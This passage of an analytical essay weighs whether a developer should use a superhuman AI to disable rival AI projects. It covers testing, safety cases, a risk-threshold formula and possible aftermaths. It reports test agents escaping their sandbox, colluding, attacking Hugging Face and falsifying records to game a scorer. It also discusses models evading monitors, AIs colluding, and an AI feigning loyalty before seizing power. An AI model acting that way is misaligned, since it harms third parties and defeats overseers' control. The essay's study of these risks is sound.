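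OpenAI points out that this evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to hide, and it found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The count alone can't show whether Astra misbehaves less often or has become better at avoiding flags. OpenAI similarly writes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

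One way to check a model without relying on its honesty is to examine the numbers inside it. OpenAI already uses probes that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Yudkowsky objects that finding a bad plan inside a medium-strength system doesn't show how to build a strong system without one. He also argues that training against the detector makes things worse, because it partly rewards bad plans that are harder to detect. A developer could instead use the detector only to decide whether to stop.

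OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within the scope its users authorise, but later versions may not keep such improvements. The newsletter writer thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the planned successor, which OpenAI shelved, was more deceptive and would press ahead without asking for permission. A company that tested one version thoroughly would have to test the next one from scratch.

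### What happened at Hugging Face

Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must break into software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but many found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

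Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 of the agents' records and the messages they exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents had joined an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They seem to have joined mainly because they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on impossible tasks, and because they tended to help other agents.

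These agents understood the limits of their task, but that did not stop the attack. So a developer who asks a system to describe its limits learns little about whether it will stay within them, even if the answer is perfect.

The incident also undermines the assumption that trials are independent. One agent discovered a way into Hugging Face's systems, another reproduced it, and hundreds then switched to the attack. If 300 copies of a system can influence each other this way, 300 clean trials may provide little more evidence than one. The records of the agents' actions were not fully reliable either. The agents expected the scorer to check for cheating, though OpenAI had never included such a check, so they worked on ways to falsify the records. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications they found were all small experiments, but they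 could not rule out having missed larger ones.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, within a scope agreed with the company. They could not query the main model involved, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents they were studying would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and they were trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to take over the world.

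Better isolation and solvable tasks might have prevented the episode. But a system carrying out a pivotal act would need access to the outside world, and part of its job might be impossible. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people get. If that is right, developers have fewer survivable failures left to learn from than the usual picture of gradual improvement suggests.

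### Plans that people could not have devised

Yudkowsky thinks that if the company can't rehearse the act, asking the system for a complete plan and having experts check it first would fail too. If the plan relies on discoveries people haven't made, the experts won't be able to trace all its consequences. He compares them to somebody in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner and still can't say why cold air would come out. He argues that if people could follow everything in the plan, the system would be weaker than they are in that field and couldn't carry out a pivotal act.

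As a general rule this is too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Nobody may be able to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give some 600-digit number, but if a machine supplies them, anyone with a computer can confirm the answer. The same would be true of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean. A company could have a system it doesn't trust write software and a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, and some of that software might make everyone's computers harder to attack.

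No proof checker like Lean exists for plans that act on the world. Engineers could inspect every atom of a GPU-melting machine and still not know what a billion copies would do in the open air. They could ask the system to explain each step, and a good explanation lets people follow ideas they would never have had. But they would have to trust that the explanation was honest and complete, and Yudkowsky points out that people couldn't guarantee this even for a human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them.

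Another AI could check the plan. OpenAI already has AI models review the reasoning and actions of other models. Yudkowsky expects this to fail among very advanced systems, which might make deals with each other at people's expense. The deals he has in mind require each system to verify the other's commitments by analysing its code, which he thinks human-level minds can't do. A weaker checker would be less able to collude, but it might not understand the plan.

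### Safety cases

Other dangerous industries don't rely on trials alone, but also use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. For a nuclear plant, such an argument can combine tests of individual parts with physical calculations and evidence that an accident would require several safeguards to fail together. This approach is attractive for AI because it doesn't require staging a disaster as a test.

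OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI training in September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines call for tamper-proof records, tracking whether models recognise tests, and thresholds that would block further progress. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover one stage of training but not deployment. thezvi thought they would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted the company to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

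A safety case against hidden disloyalty can argue that a system is incapable of disloyalty, that its disloyalty could do no harm, or that controls would contain it. A system that can shut down every other AI project is capable of harm. Showing that it is incapable of deceit also looks hard. When Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical future model, it assumed that developers would be unable to rule out the model's ability to underperform on purpose or undermine monitoring. The system's developer would then have to rely on controls strong enough to contain a system chosen for its ability to get past everyone else's controls.

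Controls have improved since July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had built the system after studying the incident. A live case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a faulty setting, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

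Monitoring a pivotal act would be much harder. A monitor at OpenAI can raise the alarm at any attempt to break into another company, but during a pivotal act the system would have been told to break into other companies. The monitor would have to distinguish authorised intrusions from unauthorised ones while the system worked too fast and too skilfully for people to follow.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During research, the company therefore depends heavily on restricting what its models can reach, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. A developer preparing a pivotal act would have to give up that protection, because a system cut off from the world can't stop other projects.

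Outsiders may be able to provide better evidence about alignment. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests fail to bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A developer would learn much more from these four assessments together than from a good test score.

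The access is narrower than the "employee-like" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo's part of the work will take six people four months. If a company with a four-month lead commissioned the same assessment on the day it finished its system, its nearest rival would catch up just as the results arrived.

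## How fear of other people's AI lowers the bar for using one's own

A developer that can't finish checking its system before rivals catch up has to decide how much of the remaining danger to accept. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a pivotal system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A regulator would reject an aircraft that dangerous, and people could keep flying in the old ones. Yudkowsky compares the pivotal system with the AGI that others will build if nobody stops them, which he thinks is almost certain to kill everyone. If he is right about that, using the pivotal system is better even at those odds.

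He doesn't expect developers to face many decisions at 49% risk. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in building a powerful system that isn't almost certain to kill everybody, and that anyone who managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He doesn't argue for this in the passage, and it may be wrong. If the risk falls gradually as researchers learn more, a developer might have a system with a 30% or 60% chance of disaster while its rivals are catching up. It would then need a way to compare the danger of its own system with the danger of theirs.

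### The decision rule

The comparison needs four probabilities:

- *p* is the chance that the developer's own system causes a catastrophe when used.
- *q* is the default risk, the chance of catastrophe if the developer does nothing and others carry on.
- *f* is the chance that a safe system still fails to stop the other projects.
- *r* is the risk of catastrophe after such a failure.

If the developer acts, a catastrophe can happen in two ways. The system itself may cause one, with probability *p*. Or the system may be safe but fail at its task, after which somebody else's AI causes the catastrophe, with probability (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*. Acting therefore reduces the total risk if

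*p* + (1 − *p*)*fr* < *q*

which rearranges to

*p* < (*q* − *fr*) / (1 − *fr*).

The right-hand side is the highest risk the developer should accept from its own system. Suppose a safe system fails one time in five (*f* = 0.2) and a failure leaves the world as dangerous as before (*r* = *q*). If the default risk is 90%, the limit is 0.72/0.82, or 88%. If the default risk is 20%, the limit is 0.16/0.96, or 17%. So a developer who thinks everyone else has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe has a reason to use a system that has an 85% chance of causing one, because doing so would lower the total risk from 90% to just under 88%.

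High default risk also makes the quality of the plan matter much less. If a safe system fails half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the limit falls only from 88% to 82% at *q* = 0.9, but it falls by a third, from 17% to 11%, at *q* = 0.2. A failed attempt might also leave the world more dangerous than inaction would have, depending on what it destroys and how others respond. At *q* = 0.9 things can't get much worse, so even *r* = 1 barely changes the limit. At *q* = 0.2, a failure that raised the later risk to 60% would cut the limit from 17% to 9%.

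The rule treats a billion deaths and human extinction as the same catastrophe. It assumes that a successful act ends the danger, although the developer would then have enormous power over everyone else. It also ignores who causes the harm. If the developer acts and the system turns out to be unaligned, the developer will have killed people who might otherwise have survived, most of whom had no part in the race.

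### Published estimates of catastrophe

The limit depends mostly on *q*, which nobody has measured. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when a state should pause its AI development, puts the typical median forecast of extinction at around 5%. It cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control. The paper uses 15% in its own calculations.

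The highest published figures apart from Yudkowsky's tend to come from people who expect AI to start improving itself soon. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, uses a 75% risk in a worked example that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds into an economic model. The figure covers 18 months of full-speed development, from an AI that can take over all software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A commenter on an essay by Dario Amodei put the chance of a takeover by unaligned AI at about 40%.

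With *f* = 0.2 and *r* = *q*, these estimates give very different limits:

| Default risk, if the estimate is right | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|
| 5% (typical median forecast of extinction) | 4% |
| 10–20% (Hinton) | 8–17% |
| 15% (used in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*) | 12% |
| 40% (the commenter) | 35% |
| 75% (AI Futures Project's worked example) | 71% |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Another commenter put extinction at 15–30%, but expected roughly 90% of the remaining futures to leave people alive but permanently sidelined, with a tiny share of the world's resources. If only extinction counts, this person's default risk is at most 30%, and the highest risk they would accept is at most 26%. If being sidelined counts too, the default risk is above 90%, and the highest risk they would accept is also above 90%, or very nearly.

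None of these figures is quite the default risk that the rule requires. Somebody who gives 15% may expect governments to step in, and might give 60% if told that they won't. The first commenter thought the chance of takeover might be about 20% if a careful company led by three months, and much lower if it led by two or three years and used the time well. On this view the default risk depends on who is ahead and by how much, so a single number isn't enough. A developer could find a respectable estimate among these to justify almost any decision, including a decision to act.

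### A third option

The rule compares using the system with doing nothing, which carries a 90% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the leading states could instead reach an agreement that would leave a 50% risk. Using the system now has to carry less than a 50% total risk, so the highest acceptable chance that the system itself causes a catastrophe is (0.5 − 0.18)/0.82, or 39%. The 0.18 stays the same because a failed act would still leave the other projects running, presumably with no agreement to restrain them. A system with a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe looks worth using if the only alternative is to let everyone carry on, but not if the agreement is available. If the developer thinks negotiators have only an even chance of getting the agreement, the alternative carries a 70% risk and the limit rises to 63%.

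In this example, even using a system known to be safe leaves an 18% risk, because the attempt has a one-in-five chance of failing and a failure leaves a 90% risk. If an agreement could bring the risk below 18%, no system would be worth using, however sure its developer was that it was aligned. *Against racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation carries much smaller risks than racing and would deliver most of the same benefits. A reader who agrees can reject the plan without knowing how safe the leader's system is.

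Slower development might be another alternative, and Gan calculates how much it could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then does the postponed development at the original speed. Because its computing power quadruples every year, the postponed development needs a smaller share of the chips, and the rest can stay on safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both meet the scenario's monthly limit on danger and keep the delay within a year.

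The 8% can't simply replace the 50% in the rule, because it covers only the risk from one company's own AI. The rival appears only as a deadline, taken from the AI Futures Project's estimate that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. If the rival's AI is dangerous, the total risk is higher. The starting numbers are also the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

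The third option might also be to use the same system later. Suppose *p* is 60% today, three more months of work would bring it down to 30%, and there is a 5% chance that a rival causes a catastrophe in those months. The total risk is about 67% if the developer acts today and about 45% if it waits and then acts. The system passes the rule today, since 60% is below 88%, but using it now would still be a serious mistake. A developer with only three weeks of lead left wouldn't have the option to wait.

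### When one's own system is dangerous for the same reason

*p* and *q* may rise together, although the argument so far has varied them separately. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so if alignment is too hard for the others, it may be too hard for the leader as well.

Suppose a developer gives 60% credence to alignment being hard, in which case both its own system and everyone else's have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. It gives 40% credence to alignment being fairly easy, in which case its own careful work leaves a 10% risk, while careless rivals leave a 50% risk. Its overall estimate of *p*, the risk from its own system, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and its estimate of *q*, the risk from everyone else's, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Leaving aside the chance that a safe system fails to stop the others, acting seems to cut the risk of catastrophe by 16 percentage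 points.

All of that gain comes from the easy world. It has a 40% probability, and acting there cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, so the gain is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the hard world, acting replaces one 90% risk with another. If a safe system also fails a fifth of the time, acting there raises the risk to about 92%, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. Yet most of the risk the developer fears from its rivals, 0.54 of the 0.74, comes from the hard world.

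Now suppose an alarming incident at another company persuades the developer that the hard world is 90% likely. The default risk rises from 0.74 to 0.86, and the developer feels more strongly that somebody must stop the others. But its own system's risk also rises, from 0.58 to 0.82, so the gain from acting shrinks from 16 points to 4. If the developer forgot to revise its risk estimate for its own system, it would think the gain had grown to 28 points. This mistake seems easy to make because the incident happened at another company.

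The two risks can differ even when they have the same cause. A pivotal system would have one narrow task and very careful makers, at least if they followed MIRI's advice, while rivals would release general systems to millions of people. The risk from rivals also comes from many attempts. If five rivals each had an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 83%, so a leader whose system was no safer than any of theirs could still greatly reduce the risk by stopping them. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal to limit each company to a 1% risk per month, a company that used its full allowance for 30 months would run a 26% risk, and five independent companies would run a combined 78% risk. But the risks would be independent only if the companies' methods failed for unrelated reasons, which is doubtful when they hire from the same universities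 and read the same papers.

Yudkowsky's beliefs are close to the hard world. He thinks current techniques will fail for everybody, so for him *p* and *q* are both nearly 1 for any system a company could build now, and acting would gain almost nothing. This fits with the fact that he doesn't urge any company to carry out a pivotal act. He asks for "justifiable cause to believe" that a pivotal system won't kill literally everyone. His 50% is a target for alignment researchers, and a company would be misreading him if it took the figure as permission to use whatever system it had.

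Shared danger can also give a state a reason to stop, even if its rival hasn't. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each side has a threshold that depends on the gap in capability between them. If the risk of catastrophe is above a side's threshold, pausing is its best response to the other side. This is possible because a state gains nothing by winning a race to build something it can't control.

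### Several developers, each judging alone

Even a developer that follows the rule correctly can misjudge the numbers. Suppose using any available system would be a mistake, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should act. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%.

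Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides on its own judgement. The member who acts is usually the one with the most favourable estimate, which is also the estimate most likely to be too favourable. Suppose the five developers put the risk from such a system at 35%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 90%, and they agree that the limit is 39%. Their average estimate is 62%, well above the limit, but the first developer will go ahead, even though none of the five is reckless.

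If the five agreed to act only when at least three of them were in favour, the chance of a mistaken act would drop from 41% to under 1%. But the agreement would also sometimes stop them from acting when acting was right. If each developer had a 70% chance of recognising such a case, at least one of them would almost certainly act without the agreement, but a majority would favour acting only about 84% of the time. Someone who thinks a pivotal act is humanity's only hope will mind the missed 16% much more than someone who thinks most such acts would be disasters.

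It is hard to imagine rivals voting on whether one of them should disable the others, and proposing a vote would warn them. A developer can get some of the benefit of a vote on its own by asking why nobody else has acted. If three others could have acted and didn't, their restraint is some evidence that acting is a bad idea. But the developer probably doesn't know what the others are able to do, so it can't tell whether they held back or lacked the means.

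The curse is weaker in two situations. If only one developer has such a system, only one can make the mistake, which is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind when he writes of a few actors or one. And if all five rely on the same tests and the same essays, they will tend to be wrong together. If their errors coincide completely, the chance of a mistaken act is 10% instead of 41%, but none of the five can correct the others. With leads of a few months, several developers might soon be able to act, so the first situation probably wouldn't last.

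Competition can produce similar results even when nobody misjudges anything. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which slows them down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives rises. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. The paper finds that consolidating the industry can help in some circumstances. This falls far short of endorsing one firm that closes all the others, but both positions share the idea that fewer competitors can mean less danger.

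### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

Ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day, can make a dangerous launch look acceptable, as other people's AI can. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

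The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, and the formula in his simplest timing model then sets a much stricter limit, as adding the option of an agreement between states did. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a fifth of what remains each year, the best plan is to wait about seven years and launch at a risk of just under 10%. Starting from 80% would lengthen the wait but not change the risk at launch, because below that level another year of safety work would save fewer lives than would be lost to ordinary deaths in that year. If safety work halved the risk every year, the launch would come when the risk reached about 3%.

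Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, since such a pause needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are now only a few months long. A pivotal act would remove that limit by stopping the competitors. Some of the risks he lists for a pause would also apply to a pivotal act. Enforcement might take a strong control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and the work might continue in secret among less scrupulous people.

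His treatment of testing is optimistic. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 80% of its safety tests, so testing usually reveals dangerous systems. He admits that the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model leaves out systems that pass every test because they recognise the tests. Such a system would make an early launch look safest when it was in fact dangerous.

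The main objections to Bostrom's calculation concern what it leaves out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that some of the models favour launching at once even at a 95% risk, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that the calculation ignores future generations, whom many living people care about, and he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That last claim is a guess about public opinion. A developer planning a pivotal act would face the same objection about consent, and couldn't ask the public without revealing the plan.

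Another reader based an objection on one of the paper's footnotes, which lets the risk stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. By that logic, it would be worth killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years per person instead of 40. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. The same reader thought that even a slight concern for humanity's survival should make people see the two cases differently, which would also count against gambling with everyone's lives.

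Critics also said that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's existence for a slim chance of immortality. A defender replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a survey in which participants, when simply asked, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. One critic answered that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead, so they can't be wholly indifferent to people not yet born.

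Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he asked readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had set aside the question of which timing would minimise the risk of extinction. Some of these caveats were lost in the retelling. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a pause near the end might make sense (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

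How much risk a developer would accept also depends on whose interests it counts. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. It found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. If several developers had a system that could end the race, the one most tolerant of risk would have the least reason to wait for the others.

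## What a failed, partial or successful attempt would leave behind

Nobody has used a superhuman AI to stop the other projects, so predictions of the aftermath rely on growth figures for AI hardware, invented scenarios and a few online arguments. The decision rule reduces the aftermath of a failed attempt to one number, *r*, the risk that somebody else's AI later causes a catastrophe. That risk depends on what rivals and governments do in the following weeks. The rule also leaves out the problems that would follow a success.

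### The system turns on its operators

An unaligned system might reveal its aims on the first day. It would already have access to rivals' networks and could copy itself onto their computers instead of disabling them. Its developers would then have to warn the companies they had just been attacking. Those companies could reasonably suspect a trick, and the system would keep spreading while they decided whether to believe the warning.

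A more patient system would have a reason to do the job properly before taking power for itself. Other projects' AIs might help people resist it or compete with it for computers, so it would want them gone as much as its operators do. The operators would see the success they had hoped for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a similar risk in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a country. If the AI only pretends to be loyal, the coup may succeed until the AI takes power for itself. A commenter on the study thought the plotters would make this easy, because they would have to rely on the AI to seize power and could hardly use people to control it.

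The same commenter pointed out that if an AI could take over a country and handed the power back, its alignment would seem to be working. This would be better evidence than any rehearsal, since the AI would have had a real opportunity to keep the power. The evidence would be much weaker if the AI still needed people to run power stations and chip factories, because it would then have a reason to wait before seizing power. The operators might not know for years whether they had succeeded.

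### A safe system fails and somebody notices

Suppose instead that an American company's system attacks ten rivals as instructed. It ruins the data and chips of five, and then an engineer at the sixth notices the intruder and publishes the evidence. Within hours, the other five projects disconnect their networks and copy their models onto machines that the attacker can't reach.

If some of the ten are Chinese, China's government would not know whether the American government ordered the attack. It might hack back, or it might treat the attack as the start of a war. The American government would have a strong reason to arrest the company's executives quickly, partly to show that it had not backed them. The company would lose its staff, its chips and its lead. If it had been the most careful developer, the race would continue without it.

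The surviving projects would also know that such a system is possible and that a competitor had been willing to use one. Each would want its own for protection, and few would spend a year checking it while somebody else might attack first. Publishing research, announcing data centres and letting in outside evaluators would help an attacker plan, so projects would probably become more secretive and might move to military sites.

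Governments might take over the AI projects. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that if superintelligence seems only a few years away, national security officials can justify almost anything to ensure their state gets there first, including nationalising AI companies. An attempted pivotal act would be strong evidence that a leading developer thought the deciding moment had already come.

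Other safety-minded developers would suffer too, because the attacker would presumably have justified its plan on grounds of safety. The next company to propose a slower pace, or inspections of everybody's data centres, would have to convince its rivals that it wasn't preparing an attack. OpenAI could say that nobody there had meant its agents to break into Hugging Face, but a company that had planned its attack would have no such excuse.

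A failure could also do some good. Governments that had ignored warnings about AI would have seen one system wreck five companies, and they might agree to controls they had rejected. Their response would depend largely on whether they blamed the technology or the people who used it. After an accident, rival states share an interest in preventing another, but a deliberate attack gives each of them a reason to arm itself. A failed pivotal act would be a deliberate attack, so it seems more likely to raise *r* than to lower it.

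### Some rivals survive

An act that destroys only part of the world's AI hardware gains time, and the hardware's growth rate gives a rough idea of how much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines. For the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025. About half of this growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones.

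Suppose a pivotal act destroys 90% of rivals' computing power, and they rebuild by multiplying what remains by 2.5 each year. They need tenfold growth to recover, which takes ln 10 / ln 2.5, or about 2.5 years. If the act destroys half, recovery takes about nine months.

But rivals would keep their knowledge, and better algorithms would let them do more with each chip. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the effective growth rate is 2.5 × 3, or 7.5 times a year. Rivals who lost 90% of their hardware would then regain their old capability in ln 10 / ln 7.5 years, or about 14 months. They would also reach every later milestone about 14 months late.

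| Share of rivals' computing power destroyed | Setback if only hardware improves | Setback if algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 60 months | 27 months |

Destroying 99% of the machines instead of 90% adds about as much time as destroying the first 90% did. It is also likely to be much harder, since the last machines would be the best hidden or best defended.

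The 30-month figure is uncertain mainly because the data from Pilz and colleagues cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing power and because the growth rate can change. Their 90% confidence interval for the hardware trend, 2.4 to 2.7 times a year, puts the figure between 28 and 32 months. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, but it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. If governments that had just lost 90% of their machines paid for a similar surge, they could recover in about 15 months, even without better algorithms.

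The calculation also assumes that rivals have to rebuild their chip supply from a tenth of its former size. That would be about right if the act also destroyed nine-tenths of the world's chipmaking capacity, but rivals would recover much faster if the factories survived. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so the industry made two-thirds of the year-end stock that year. If output kept growing 2.5 times a year, intact factories could replace a lost 90% in about eight months. To delay rivals for years, a system would therefore have to stop the factories too, and some of them also make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment.

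Other assumptions probably make the setback look too short. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms. In Cotra's simple model, which weights researchers' work and experimental computing power equally, losing 90% of the chips cuts research output by about two-thirds. The threefold rate may also be too high. The OpenAI estimate that Ngo cited, a 44-fold improvement in seven years, is only about 1.7-fold a year, which would lengthen the setback from 14 months to about 19.

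The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI hardware matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of that hardware, the equivalent of more than 1.5 million H100s would remain. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips. The surviving hardware would belong to many different owners, but a government that felt under attack could requisition it. The attack also would not stop a rival that had already finished a dangerous system, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

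A partial attempt might also miss the projects that face the least outside scrutiny. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, at 86 sites. A saboteur with only that information would miss more than half of the computing power. A superhuman system would find more, but it would presumably have the most trouble finding secret government projects. If it missed those and stopped the well-known companies, it would have removed the developers that regulators and journalists can watch.

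Much of the damage would fall on people who were not building AGI. Epoch AI reports that the top AI laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing power, and that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of it at the end of 2025. Most of the five rent computers to other businesses, so burning their chips could interrupt a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's analysis of its scans. Sparing the chips would leave rivals with machines to rent, because the same data centre can serve a hospital one week and train a model the next.

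After a partial act, the developer would still have its own chips, so a four-month lead might grow to about 18 months. Its safety team had wanted twelve months to check the system, but the company would already have used it. The company could spend the extra time checking a successor, if the victims and their governments left it alone.

### The act works for a time

An act that reaches every rival may still not stop them permanently. When the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky appeared on LessWrong in November 2021, several readers raised objections to the idea of machines that melt GPUs. One pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work. Chip designers could also study the machines, learn how they recognise a GPU, and design an AI chip that looks like something harmless. Another reader asked what the machines would do about a project spread across thousands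 of small computers.

One reply was that the machines would also have to stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, so that AGI development would stay suspended until somebody unlocked it, instead of suffering a brief and costly delay. Another participant accepted that the operators might have to make further moves, but thought they would have the means. That may be right, but the operators would then have to keep enforcing the ban indefinitely. Each time designers found a way around the rules, the operators would have to ban more kinds of computer, which would do more harm to the economy. They would also have to keep the system running, and if it had even a 1% chance each year of doing something catastrophic, the chance over 20 years would be about 18%.

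### Whether a government would seize the system

In the same discussion, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the team that melted the GPUs. The reader expected that, without such backing, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as the act occurred, confiscate its AGI and make the team use it for other goals.

Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could probably melt other things almost as easily, or at least convincingly threaten to. But he conceded that he couldn't see how a team would realistically get into that position, even if it had solved alignment. He didn't expect the owners of the big laboratories, or their governments, to knowingly go along with any pivotal act. He could more easily imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a secretive team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. He said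 this was another problem he didn't know how to solve, though it looked much less impossible to him than alignment.

The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough. Larger governments would want the AGI for themselves, and a small state that had just destroyed a lot of other people's property would face great legal and diplomatic pressure. Someone replied that threatening Singapore would look less attractive if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. More broadly, the reader worried that a miracle might solve alignment while the political problem remained because nobody had worked on it.

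The location of data centres makes the political problem worse. The United States hosts about 75% of the computing power in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled. If their figures are representative, an act that spared American data centres could destroy at most a quarter of the total. That would gain about four months, or less than two if algorithms became three times as efficient each year. An act large enough to matter would therefore have to destroy property in the United States, where the developer would probably have its own offices.

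The developer would then have to decide whether to hand the system over to its own government. If it did, a few officials would control a system that could disable any computer on Earth, and they might not share the developer's reasons for building it. If it refused, it could keep the system only by threatening the state, which most people would call a coup even if the developer's motives were good.

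### Time pressure after every rival has stopped

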